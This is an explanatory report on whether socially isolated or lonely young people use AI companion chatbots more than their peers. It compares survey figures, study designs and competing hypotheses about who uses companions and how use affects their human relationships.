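# Whether socially isolated young people are disproportionately drawn to AI companions

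## What it means for isolated young people to be over-represented

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance. Companies sell some apps specifically for these purposes, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Many parents, journalists and politicians suspect that most of the young people who use AI companions are lonely. The question is whether lonely or isolated people aged about 11 to 29 use them more than their peers do, and if so, by how much and why.

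People often conflate the idea that most young people use AI companions with the idea that lonely young people are especially likely to use them. In July 2025 Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology, published a survey of teenagers. Its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called companion use "mainstream teen behavior" and quoted the group's founder saying that "kids and teens have never felt more alone". Both statements could be true, but loneliness can't distinguish users from other teenagers if nearly all teenagers use companions. If loneliness does distinguish them, calling their behavior "mainstream" is misleading.

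Whether isolated young people are over-represented determines what parents should watch for. An article in Scientific American suggests identifying children who already struggle with social skills or making friends. That is good advice if such children make up most of the users, or most of the users who come to harm. Otherwise, parents of sociable children may be less watchful than they should be.

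Companies have to choose between adding protections that switch on when a user seems isolated and changing the product for everyone, and they now make that choice under legal scrutiny. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had hurt children.

Lawmakers have mostly based restrictions on age. The New York law that Levy described, signed on 28 October 2026, forbids a dozen companion features for users under 18, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has a real relationship with the child. California's September 2026 law sets time limits for minors (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Those limits are the same for popular and friendless teenagers, and whether that is sensible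 depends partly on who uses AI companions.

### Loneliness and isolation

Loneliness is the distressing feeling of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Social isolation is having few social contacts or ties, whether or not one feels lonely. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the same distinction in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025).

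Social isolation is a lack of contact with other people, and it doesn't always coincide with loneliness. A sixteen-year-old who lives on a farm might see one friend at weekends and spend the rest of his free time repairing engines. He is isolated, but he isn't lonely because he wants nothing more. Another sixteen-year-old might eat lunch with the same eight people every day and still be lonely, because she is convinced that none of them would notice if she stopped coming.

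Many isolated young people are not among the loneliest. *Social isolation, loneliness and depression in young adulthood* (Matthews, Danese and colleagues, 2016) measured isolation and loneliness in about 2,060 eighteen-year-old twins born in England and Wales. The correlation between the two was 0.39, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Of the most isolated quarter, 51% were also in the loneliest quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The study measured isolation by asking about support ("I can count on my friends when things go wrong"), because living alone or being unmarried is a weak indicator of isolation at eighteen. Answers to such questions partly reflect perception, so a count of contacts might overlap with loneliness even less.

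Whether a study measures isolation or loneliness can affect its results. In the same data, isolation and loneliness were each associated with symptoms of depression, but when Matthews and colleagues included both in one statistical model, the coefficient for isolation shrank by 69% and the one for loneliness hardly changed. Similarly, a link between isolation and the use of companion chatbots might mostly reflect loneliness, or vice versa, and a survey that measures only one of the two can't distinguish between these possibilities.

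Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The psychologist Daniel Russell published its third version, which has 20 questions, in 1996. SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, a page in an online collection of research tools, lists all of them. One is "How often do you feel left out?" The answers are scored 1 (never), 2 (rarely), 3 (sometimes) or 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scoring for positively worded questions, such as "How often do you feel part of a group of friends?", so that "always" scores 1 and "never" scores 4. The 20 scores add up to a total between 20 and 80, and a higher total means more loneliness. Some researchers use the average instead, which gives a score between 1 and 4.

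The scale has no specific cutoff for loneliness, as *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* notes before treating totals of 60 and above as the lonelier group. In *Lonely children and adolescents are less healthy and report less social support*, researchers gave schoolchildren a four-question version scored from 0 to 16. They found no standard cutoff for that version either and used one from earlier studies.

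Surveys often use shorter versions because they have limited room. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) recommends three questions for people aged 16 and over, on lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. ONS's *Recommended national indicators of loneliness* (2018) gives plainer wording for ages 10 to 15, because children find "companionship" and "isolation" hard to read and interpret them differently. Children instead report how often they feel they have "no one to talk to". ONS also recommends a direct question, "How often do you feel lonely?", but advises against combining its answer with the others in one score.

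Differences in questions and cutoffs probably explain part of the variation in published figures, though country and age matter too. WHO puts loneliness at 17–21% of people aged 13 to 29. Parker (2026), in *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study*, reported it in close to half of people aged 18 to 24. Russell wrote his questions long before anyone could chat with Replika, so it is unclear whether a teenager who talks to it every night would count it when a survey asks whether she lacks companionship.

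### Companion apps and companion use

Companion apps are built around a relationship with the user. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a slide presentation by Common Sense Media researcher Robb, describes the best-known ones. On Character.AI, people talk to fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures, or make their own characters. Replika's makers market it as a personal "friend" or "partner". It remembers earlier conversations, and users can shape its looks and personality.

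Companion use is wider than the use of dedicated companion apps, because it includes using any chatbot for social or emotional purposes rather than for information or schoolwork. A boy who asks ChatGPT whether his best friend is angry with him is engaged in companion use, but not when he asks it to balance a chemical equation. The same distinction applies to My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. Counting only the users of dedicated apps would miss companion use of these other chatbots. For teenagers, it may miss more than it used to, since Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 and some of them may have moved elsewhere.

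The share of teenagers counted as users of AI companions depends heavily on how researchers word the question. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the survey report behind the slides, used a definition that included ChatGPT or Claude used "as companions", and 72% of US teenagers said they had used one. A few months later, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked about particular uses. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

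In a Danish survey of 1,599 high-school students by Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt, 234 said they had had a "friend-like" conversation with a chatbot in the past month. When the researchers read the students' descriptions of these conversations, they found that most were practical and only 39 students had been chatting socially or looking for support, according to *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025). Whether users are lonelier than their classmates may therefore depend on whether "users" means the 234 students or the 39.

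Legal definitions depend on what the software can do, rather than on what a person does with it, which is what matters for a study of who uses companions. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a law on companion chatbots, covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can keep up a relationship over many interactions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads this to mean that a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether the law covers it, so general assistants may well be covered. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) points out that five of the twelve US states with such laws go further and cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

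### A worked example

A group is over-represented when it makes up a larger share of users than of the population. For example, a hypothetical town has 1,000 young people, of whom 150 are isolated. Half of the isolated ones use AI companions, as do 30% of the others.

| | Use companions | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Not isolated | 255 | 595 | 850 |
| All | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

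Isolated people are 15% of the town and 23% of the users (75 out of 330), so they are over-represented. One of the two usual measures of the strength of such a link is the relative risk, which divides one group's rate of use by the other's. Here it is 50% divided by 30%, or 1.67, so an isolated young person in this town is 67% more likely to use a companion than one who isn't isolated.

The odds of using a companion are the number of people who use one divided by the number who don't. These odds are 75 to 75, or 1, for isolated young people and 255 to 595, or about 0.43, for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.33.

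Both numbers correctly describe the same town, but the odds ratio of 2.33 doesn't mean "more than twice as likely". The mistake is easy to make because logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives an example from a malaria trial: 73.8% of people with fever got tested where the test was subsidised and 51% where it wasn't, a relative risk of 1.45 and an odds ratio of 2.7. The two measures are close when the outcome is rare, at about 10% or less according to *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*. If 5% of the isolated and 3% of the others used companions, the relative risk would still be 1.67, but the odds ratio would be 1.70. The mistake therefore matters most when companion use is defined so broadly that a large share of teenagers count as users.

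In this town, isolated people are more likely to use companions, but 255 of the 330 users (77%) are not isolated. The 75 isolated users are 50% of the 150 isolated people but only 23% of all users. Even if all 150 isolated people used companions, they would make up only 37% of users, because the non-isolated group is so much bigger.

Lonely or isolated people can also make up most of the users. If a looser cutoff counted 500 of the 1,000 as lonely and the rates stayed at 50% and 30%, the relative risk would still be 1.67, but 250 of the 400 users, or 63%, would be lonely. The same can happen with only 150 isolated people if the behaviour is much rarer. If 20% of them and 2% of the others engaged in daily romantic role-play, there would be 30 isolated users and 17 others. Working out whether the typical user is isolated therefore requires the size of the isolated group as well as the relative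 risk.

This also matters for harm. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* retells the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's observation that many people at small risk can produce more cases of disease than a few people at high risk. Suppose that AI companions harm 8% of the isolated users in the town and 4% of the others. The isolated users then have twice the risk, but there are 6 cases among them and about 10 among the others.

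### What each kind of study can show

A population survey samples young people whether or not they use chatbots. It is the natural way to find out whether isolated people are over-represented, because it can fill in all four cells of the table. Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues surveyed 39,761 Canadian students in grades 4 to 12, and the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* summarises the results. Among the 21% who had turned to a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, 57.7% met the study's criteria for serious emotional problems, against 29.2% of the other students. Those percentages give the share of users who are in distress. Turned round, they imply that roughly 35% of the distressed students and 14% of the rest had used a chatbot this way, a relative risk of about 2.5. (Distress is not isolation, of course, though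 the users also reported more loneliness.)

Bonnesen's study was cross-sectional, meaning it measured everyone once, so it can't show whether distress or chatbot use came first. Distress may have led students to the chatbot, the chatbot may have deepened the distress, or something else, such as bullying, may have caused both. *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* describes such studies as generally unsuitable for drawing conclusions about cause. Their results also depend on who agrees to answer. Herbener warned that students with a particular interest in chatbots may have been more willing to take part in the Danish survey.

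A sample of only users is much easier to collect, but it cannot show who is more likely to adopt a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who all used Replika. Thirty of them volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts, a useful finding that only users could have reported. But suppose a researcher interviews all 330 users in the town and finds that 23% are isolated. If 15% of the whole town is isolated, isolated people are over-represented among users. If 23% is, isolation is unrelated to use, and if 30% is, isolated people are less likely than others to use companions. The researcher can't tell which is true without data on the 670 non-users. Researchers sometimes use a published national figure instead, but it may come from a different age group or use a different cutoff, and for loneliness those differences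 can be larger than the effect in question. Users-only samples can still show what reasons people give for using a companion, or whether lonelier users spend longer on it.

A longitudinal study measures the same people several times. Researchers can record how lonely teenagers are before they have ever used a companion, then check a year later who has started. If the lonelier ones took it up more often, loneliness came first. Researchers can also follow users to see whether their loneliness rises or falls afterwards. This is better evidence than a single survey provides, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. A girl who changes schools in September may be lonely by October and using Character.AI by December, and the move could have caused both.

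Experiments are the best test of how chatbots affect people because researchers assign participants to groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness. In the experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who stopped using AI became less lonely than a control group, and the drop was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

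Experiments that randomly assign young people to use an AI companion can't show who would have chosen to download one. The closest an experiment can come is to offer people a choice and record who picks what. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 young people aged 11 to 15 two chatbot conversations, one warm and personal, the other friendly but explicit that an AI has no feelings. The difference in how the children rated the two is experimental evidence about conversational style. The study also found that those who preferred the warm version had poorer relationships with family and peers, but this finding is a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign the quality of a child's relationships.

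## Four explanations of who uses AI companions and what follows

People who argue about lonely teenagers and chatbots are often answering different questions. Two of the explanations concern who starts using AI companions. The compensation hypothesis is that people turn to chatbots to make up for a lack of human contact. The ordinary-use view is that companion use is common among young people and comes mostly from curiosity and a wish for entertainment. The other two concern what happens to users. The displacement hypothesis is that users spend less time with other people and confide in them less because they turn to a chatbot instead. The bridge hypothesis is that a chatbot gives users practice, confidence or relief that leads to more human contact.

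Researchers developed these ideas before today's chatbots existed, to explain how email, chat rooms and instant messaging affected people's social lives. One of those researchers, the social psychologist Robert Kraut, later co-wrote a study of chatbot users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025).

### The dispute over the early internet

In 1995 and 1996, Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, and logged how long each person spent online. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households over the next year or two. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with the rest of their household, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because the families used the internet heavily for communication, which usually does people good.

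The researchers surveyed the families before connecting them, so they could account for how lonely each person already was. But they didn't assign anyone to heavy or light use, so other causes remain possible.

*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) followed up 208 of the participants and found that the negative effects had dissipated. An earlier version of the same work, *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001), reports that only the link with stress remained. In the later period, heavier use no longer predicted rising loneliness, and it predicted a fall in depressive symptoms.

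The team also followed more than 400 people whose households had recently bought a computer or a television. To make this an experiment, they gave free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and $225 to the rest. But within six months, 84% of the households without the free service were online anyway, compared with 94% of those with it, so the researchers abandoned the comparison and merged the groups. Trials of chatbots have a similar problem, because the control group can open ChatGPT at any time. In this sample, people who used the internet more saw friends and family face to face slightly more often over the year, and their social circles grew.

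Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier, although the difference was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.08). The researchers called this pattern "rich get richer". According to Carnegie Mellon News (2001), Kraut told The New York Times that extraverts like making new friends and were using the technology to express themselves.

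The communication researchers Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter attributed the change to a shift in who teenagers talked to online. In the mid-1990s few of a teenager's friends were online, so going online often meant talking to strangers in public chat rooms. Ten years later most of their friends were online, and teenagers mainly used instant messaging to talk to friends they already had. In *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (2009), Valkenburg and Peter concluded that online communication improves adolescents' social lives only when they mostly talk with existing friends or use a technology suited to that.

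Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, pointed out that the displacement hypothesis and its rival, which they called the stimulation hypothesis, both assume that time spent with friends improves friendships and that better friendships make teenagers happier. The hypotheses differ only on whether communicating online reduces that time, as the displacement hypothesis holds, or increases it. The researchers' evidence included a survey of 1,210 Dutch internet users aged 10 to 17.

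In the Dutch data, teenagers who spent longer on instant messaging also spent more time with their friends (a standardised coefficient of 0.15). Time in public chat rooms had no detectable relation to time with friends (0.02). This fits the explanation about who teenagers were talking to, since 91% of respondents said they often or always used instant messaging to talk to existing friends, and only 37% said the same of chat rooms. But the link for messaging is weak, and the survey was cross-sectional, so Valkenburg and Peter accepted that teenagers with good friendships might send more messages.

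Lumping different uses together can also produce a misleading correlation. In *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being*, a separate survey of 816 adolescents, Valkenburg and Peter (2007) at first found that those who communicated more online had lower well-being. The direct negative relation disappeared when they accounted for how close the adolescents were to their friends and how much they talked to strangers.

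### Who starts

According to the compensation explanation, people need company and look elsewhere when their own lives don't provide enough. Kim and colleagues take this idea from research on earlier digital media, in which lonely or socially anxious people go online to meet needs that are unmet offline. In the original theory, part of the appeal was that typing hides blushing or a shaking voice.

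The other premise is that a chatbot is an easy substitute for talking to a friend. It is available at two in the morning, classmates won't hear about the conversation, and nobody needs an invitation to talk to it. A girl with close friends gains little from this because she can usually talk to one of them, but a girl with no friends may otherwise have nobody to talk to. If both premises are right, lonely young people have more reason to start using chatbots and should be over-represented among users.

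Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, then at the London School of Economics, developed a broader version in *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013). He proposed that heavy internet use, which many researchers were treating as an addiction, was often a way of coping with offline problems, and he called it compensatory internet use. His doctoral thesis, *Excessive internet use*, drew on psychological research on coping and on a 1962 paper by Elihu Katz and David Foulkes, who suggested that people use mass media partly to compensate for what is missing from their lives. On his account, users are making understandable choices that can help them, harm them or do both.

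Lonely people may not always go online to find friends. In *Problematizing excessive online gaming and its psychological predictors*, Kardefelt-Winther (2014) surveyed 702 players of World of Warcraft, an online game in which thousands of people play together. Lonelier players were more likely to play to escape from real life (a correlation of 0.33), but no more likely to play for company (−0.01). He suggested that socialising inside a game may not make up for a lack of friends outside it. Similarly, a lonely boy might spend his evenings in a fantasy role-play on Character.AI without wanting any of the characters as a friend. A survey that asked only about friendship would miss users like him.

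Kardefelt-Winther also warned against measuring loneliness on its own. Lonelier players reported more problems from playing, such as lost sleep and skipped meals, but the link was no longer significant when he controlled for stress. He used a strict threshold, though, and the link would have been significant at the conventional 5% level. His warning is still useful for studies of AI companions, because researchers who measure loneliness but not stress could mistake the effects of stress for those of loneliness.

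On the ordinary-use view, isolation should predict little about who starts using a chatbot, because chatbots are easy to try. Many are free and run on a phone the teenager already owns. Teenagers try them out of curiosity, because a friend has shown them something funny, or because they are bored, and these reasons apply to popular teenagers too. *The rich get richer*, by Freberg, Adams and colleagues, described a similar divide in research on earlier media, between a "global use paradigm" and a "deficiency paradigm", in which people use media to make up for unsatisfying face-to-face contact.

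The history of the internet gives this view some support. Valkenburg and Peter's 2009 review describes an early study by Gustavo Mesch in which only 11% of the adolescents surveyed were online. Those with fewer friends were more likely to use the internet. By the time of the review, most studies instead found that socially competent adolescents used instant messaging more. Loneliness may therefore distinguish a technology's early users but stop predicting use once the technology is common. If AI companions follow the same course, surveys from 2023 and 2026 could produce different results and both be accurate.

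Valkenburg and Peter use "rich get richer" to mean that sociable adolescents use a new medium more. This claim is stronger than the ordinary-use view because it implies that isolated people are under-represented. It could be true of some companion use, since a girl with a boyfriend and several close friends has more quarrels to ask ChatGPT about than an isolated girl does.

Kiesler and colleagues used the same phrase to mean that sociable people benefit more, and "social compensation" to mean that people with little support benefit most. Van Zalk (2011) also used "social compensation" for a benefit, after finding that chatting with people known only online improved young adults' emotional adjustment. A study can support "compensation" in this sense without showing whether lonely people are over-represented among a medium's users.

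Compensation and ordinary use may each explain part of what young people do. Socially anxious adolescents used online communication less in most of the studies that Valkenburg and Peter reviewed, but they more often preferred it to face-to-face conversation for discussing personal matters. Among the Pittsburgh computer and television buyers, people with weaker social support were more likely to use the internet to meet new people or visit chat rooms. Similarly, a teenager might try Replika out of curiosity and still be confiding in it three months later because she is lonely.

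### What happens next

The displacement argument starts from the fact that time is limited. In Valkenburg and Peter's reconstruction of the original version, the internet encourages adolescents to form superficial relationships with strangers, which take time from existing relationships and so reduce their social connectedness and well-being. Kraut's team described this in 1998 as "substituting weak ties for strong ones".

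In an interview that the Markle Foundation published, Kraut attributed people's choice of worse contact to convenience. He said adults watched over two hours of television a day and spent less than an hour visiting and talking with friends, even though they much preferred the friends, because television was easier. He suspected that online contact was replacing better contact for the same reason, saying "the easy is driving out the good". He also thought people would find the loss hard to notice, because they know what they did online but not what they would have done otherwise.

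For chatbots, the argument covers confiding in friends as well as spending time with them. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, describes displacement as a loss of time and "psychological resources", and adds that a chatbot offers no genuine reciprocity. Valkenburg and Peter argue that friendships become closer when people tell each other about their feelings and worries. They cite their own longitudinal study, in which adolescents who disclosed more online had better friendships within a year. If a boy has already told Replika about his parents' divorce, he may feel less need to tell his best friend, and the two may end up less close.

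The weakest step in the displacement argument is the assumption that the time would otherwise be spent with other people. As the Pittsburgh computer and television buyers got online, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. The most isolated teenagers also have little human contact to lose. Sara Kiesler, who worked on both of the Pittsburgh studies, said in the Markle interview that the internet "might be a lifesaver" for someone with nobody around. A moderately sociable teenager could therefore lose more friendships to displacement than a friendless one, though a friendless one might lose the chance to make any.

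The bridge hypothesis concerns people who want company but find it hard to approach anyone. Valkenburg and Peter (2011) argued that online communication gives adolescents more control over how they present themselves, because they can be anonymous, take their time over a reply and reach others easily. A chatbot also lets them rehearse. A boy who wants to ask a classmate to the cinema can try out different ways of asking without embarrassing himself. This works as a bridge only if he goes on to ask the classmate, and if his new confidence survives a real conversation in which the classmate may laugh.

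Relief could also help by calming a student after a humiliating lunch, which may make her readier to go back to the canteen the next day. But if talking to a chatbot eases her loneliness every evening, she may feel less need for company and keep putting off joining the drama club. Feeling less lonely after a chat is therefore compatible with both the bridge and the displacement hypotheses. To distinguish between them, researchers have to measure how much contact students have with people afterwards.

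### When there is nobody at the other end

Vorac, Schmidtova and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI*, describe earlier digital technologies mainly as channels between people, whereas with a chatbot the other party isn't human. The encouraging findings about instant messaging are therefore a poor guide to AI companions. Messaging a friend can lead directly to meeting her, but chatting with a character on Character.AI can lead to contact with people only through what the user learns or feels. The harm in Pittsburgh probably faded partly because more of people's friends and relatives came online, but a Character.AI user is still talking to a chatbot however many friends have the app.

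The difference also weakens the "rich get richer" argument. Kiesler and colleagues reasoned that sociable people might gain more from the internet because they have the skills to get friendly responses. A chatbot is usually friendly to everyone, including people who are awkward or rude or who disappear for a month, so sociable people lose that advantage. It also becomes a more attractive substitute for human company to people whom others ignore, particularly if it seems human.

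Compensation is more plausible for chatbots than it was for the internet, and the bridge hypothesis is less plausible. These are arguments rather than findings, and Xiao cautions that the existing support for compensation comes largely from older media such as instant messaging. Displacement is harder to judge. A stranger from a chat room can become a real friend and a chatbot can't, so time spent with a chatbot might be a greater loss. But a teenager who gets an invitation can close the app and go, because nobody is waiting for a reply.

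### How the views combine

Compensation is compatible with either displacement or the bridge hypothesis. Lonely teenagers might turn to chatbots and then see even less of other people, or find it easier to make friends. The ordinary-use view is also compatible with either outcome. The families in the 1998 study had more social ties than average and went online because researchers gave them a computer, yet the heavier users still seemed to lose contact with people.

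Whether lonely students turn to chatbots and whether chatbots then displace their friends are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Herbener and Damholdt's Danish survey found that students who sought social support from chatbots were lonelier. Vorac and colleagues describe this result as "compensatory patterns more consistent with displacement", but a single survey can't show whether using chatbots then led the students to lose friends.

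Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo (2018), in *Loneliness and Social Internet Use*, argue that loneliness and social internet use affect each other. In their model, social internet use reduces loneliness when people use it as a "way-station" to other people and increases it when they use it to withdraw. Lonely people are more likely to withdraw, so compensation and displacement could reinforce each other. They cite a study of Facebook in which people who wanted to make new friends became less lonely over time, while those compensating for poor social skills became lonelier.

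If chatbots work the same way, the displacement and bridge hypotheses could each be true of different people, and a study that found no average effect might be combining gains for some users with losses for others. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) makes the related proposal that romantic chatbots intensify whatever emotional state a user already has.

A survey that finds more loneliness among users doesn't establish compensation, because displacement would produce the same result. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companion use to lower well-being through reduced human interaction. The bridge hypothesis could also explain the survey result. If teenagers stop using a chatbot once it has helped them make friends, the remaining users will be lonelier than average.

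### What each view predicts

In the table below, the experiments that test compensation and ordinary use let participants choose whether to use a chatbot, while those that test displacement and the bridge hypothesis assign them to use one or to stop.

| View | Surveys | Longitudinal studies | Experiments | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Lonely or isolated young people use companions more, especially for comfort, company or escape | Loneliness before first use predicts who starts | Given a choice of activities, lonely participants pick the chatbot more often | Lonely non-users are no more likely than other non-users to start |
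| Ordinary use | Rates are similar whether or not people are lonely, and most users cite curiosity or fun; in the "rich get richer" version, sociable people use companions more | Access, age and friends' use predict who starts, and earlier loneliness adds little | Easier access raises use about equally among lonely and other participants | Lonely people start much more often than others with the same access and general use of technology |
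| Displacement | Heavier users spend less time with people and confide in them less, though compensation could also explain this | Increases in use come before decreases in human contact | People assigned to use a chatbot see others less than a control group, and people assigned to stop see them more | Human contact holds steady or rises, and chatbot time replaces television or other solitary activities |
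| Bridge | No clear prediction, because people whom the chatbot has helped may have stopped using it | Use comes before increases in human contact, particularly among shy or isolated people | People assigned to practise with a chatbot later approach others more than a control group does | Users feel better after chatting but have no more contact with people months later |

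## How many young people use AI companions, and for what

The ordinary-use view rests mainly on surveys in which many teenagers report using AI companions and few give loneliness as a reason. The best known, which Robb and Mann reported for Common Sense Media, covered 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of these teenagers, 72% had used a companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

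Of the teenagers, 33% reported at least one social use: practising conversation or social skills (18%), seeking emotional or mental health support (12%), role-playing (12%), treating the companion as a friend (9%) or flirting with it (8%). More (46%) saw companions as a tool or program.

Robb and Mann also let the 758 users choose up to three reasons for using companions.

| Reason | Share of users |
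|---|---|
| It's entertaining | 30% |
| I'm curious about the technology | 28% |
| It gives advice | 18% |
| It's always available when I need someone to talk to | 17% |
| It doesn't judge me | 14% |
| I can say things I wouldn't tell friends or family | 12% |
| It's easier than talking to real people | 9% |
| It helps me practise social skills | 7% |
| It helps me feel less lonely | 6% |

This is roughly the ranking that the ordinary-use view predicts, with fun and curiosity at the top and loneliness at the bottom.

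Most users (80%) also spent more time with friends than with AI companions, while 13% spent about the same amount of time with each and 6% spent less time with friends. But the question counted time with friends online as well as in person, so even users who spend little time with friends could be in the 80%. For example, a boy who opens Character.AI twice a month will spend more time with friends unless he has almost none.

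### Loneliness as a reason

The 6% figure probably understates how often loneliness plays a part. A lonely girl could truthfully answer that she uses Replika because it is entertaining and always available, without ticking the box about loneliness. She might also be embarrassed to tick it, and Robb and Mann warn that teenagers may underreport behaviour they consider a problem.

Researchers get much higher figures when they ask teenagers to agree or disagree with a statement. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France who had already used a chatbot. Among the Americans, 57% of daily users and 27% of less frequent users agreed that their chatbot helped them feel less lonely. French teenagers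 were the least enthusiastic of the three groups, and their figures were 41% and 24%.

People can feel less lonely after using a chatbot without having used it for that reason, so these results don't contradict the 6%. But a question's wording can change the results a lot, even within one group of people. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a May 2026 Elon University poll of US adults (not the study of the same name that Kraut co-wrote), found that 20% of adults classed as companion users had used AI in the past six months when they felt lonely. In the same group, 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone".

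Few young people choose loneliness when asked to pick their reasons for using AI companions from a list, but many frequent users say that chatbots make them feel less lonely. The ordinary-use view is right about the reasons young people pick, but it largely leaves out this relief from loneliness.

### Narrower questions

In September and October 2025, McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Pew about what they used chatbots for. 57% had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Among the 64% who used chatbots, about a quarter had chatted casually with one and nearly a fifth had looked for emotional support or advice.

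Pew's results support the claim that entertainment is a common reason for using chatbots. They give less support to the claim that companion use is widespread, because entertainment includes uses such as asking ChatGPT for a limerick, which isn't companion use. On Pew's figures, most American teenagers have never used a chatbot for company or comfort.

OnSide's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025) reports similar results for England. The polling company YouGov surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 for OnSide, a charity that supports youth centres. The headline finding was that 39% had turned to AI for "advice, company or support", but "support" included homework, and 59% of this group had used AI for schoolwork. Only 12% of the group wanted company or someone to talk to, which is about 5% of all the young people surveyed.

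When OnSide asked young people why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 51% said it was quicker, 35% were curious and 35% found it fun. Another 19% found it easier than talking to a real person, and 6% had nobody else to talk to. Curiosity and fun were again much more common reasons than isolation. But many of these young people mainly wanted help with revision, so it makes sense that they chose a chatbot for speed. Their answers don't show why the smaller group wanted company.

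### Why the figures range from 5% to 72%

The table below gives each figure as a share of all the young people surveyed. The 5% is calculated from OnSide's results.

| Survey | Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| OnSide | England, 11–18 | Turned to AI for advice, company or support, including homework | 39% |
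| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Used companions for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Used companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| OnSide | England, 11–18 | Turned to AI for company or someone to talk to | 5% |

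On similar questions about emotional support, both American surveys found a figure of 12%. Most of the gap between 72% and 12% therefore seems to come from what each question counted, and the few months between the surveys probably mattered little.

Robb and Mann's definition was broad even apart from its inclusion of ChatGPT and Claude. One of their examples of using a companion was chatting about "anything on your mind". They told teenagers that homework helpers didn't count, but some may have missed this. In Klein (2025), *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, Robb wondered whether some of the 72% of teenagers who reported using a companion had confused companions with systems such as ChatGPT, though he thought the true number was "likely still a lot of kids". His data give grounds for this doubt, since only 33% of teenagers reported a social use.

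Surveys that ask whether someone has "ever" used an AI companion also count people who tried Character.AI once. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that among those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, but only 13% did so at least once a week.

Surveys that seem to cover the same behaviour can produce very different figures. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* found that one in four of nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales had turned to a chatbot for mental health support. OnSide's survey included advice about mental health in a long list of options and listed help with feelings separately. Only 11% of the 39% chose mental health advice, or about 4% of all respondents. The Youth Endowment Fund surveyed slightly older children on average, but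 age is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

Survey estimates also depend on who takes part. About 30% of the American chatbot users in Bickham and colleagues' survey said they frequently socialised with chatbots for companionship. If 64% of teenagers use chatbots, that is about 19% of all American teenagers, which is more than the 16% in Pew's survey who had ever had a casual conversation with one. The surveys were conducted only weeks apart, and asking about frequent use should give a lower figure than asking about any use.

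Pew's figure is probably more accurate for American teenagers in general, because Pew drew its participants from a panel that recruits households at random. The figure could still be somewhat low, because Pew reached the teenagers through their parents. Only 18% of the parents were comfortable with their child getting emotional support from a chatbot, and some teenagers may have been reluctant to admit to it.

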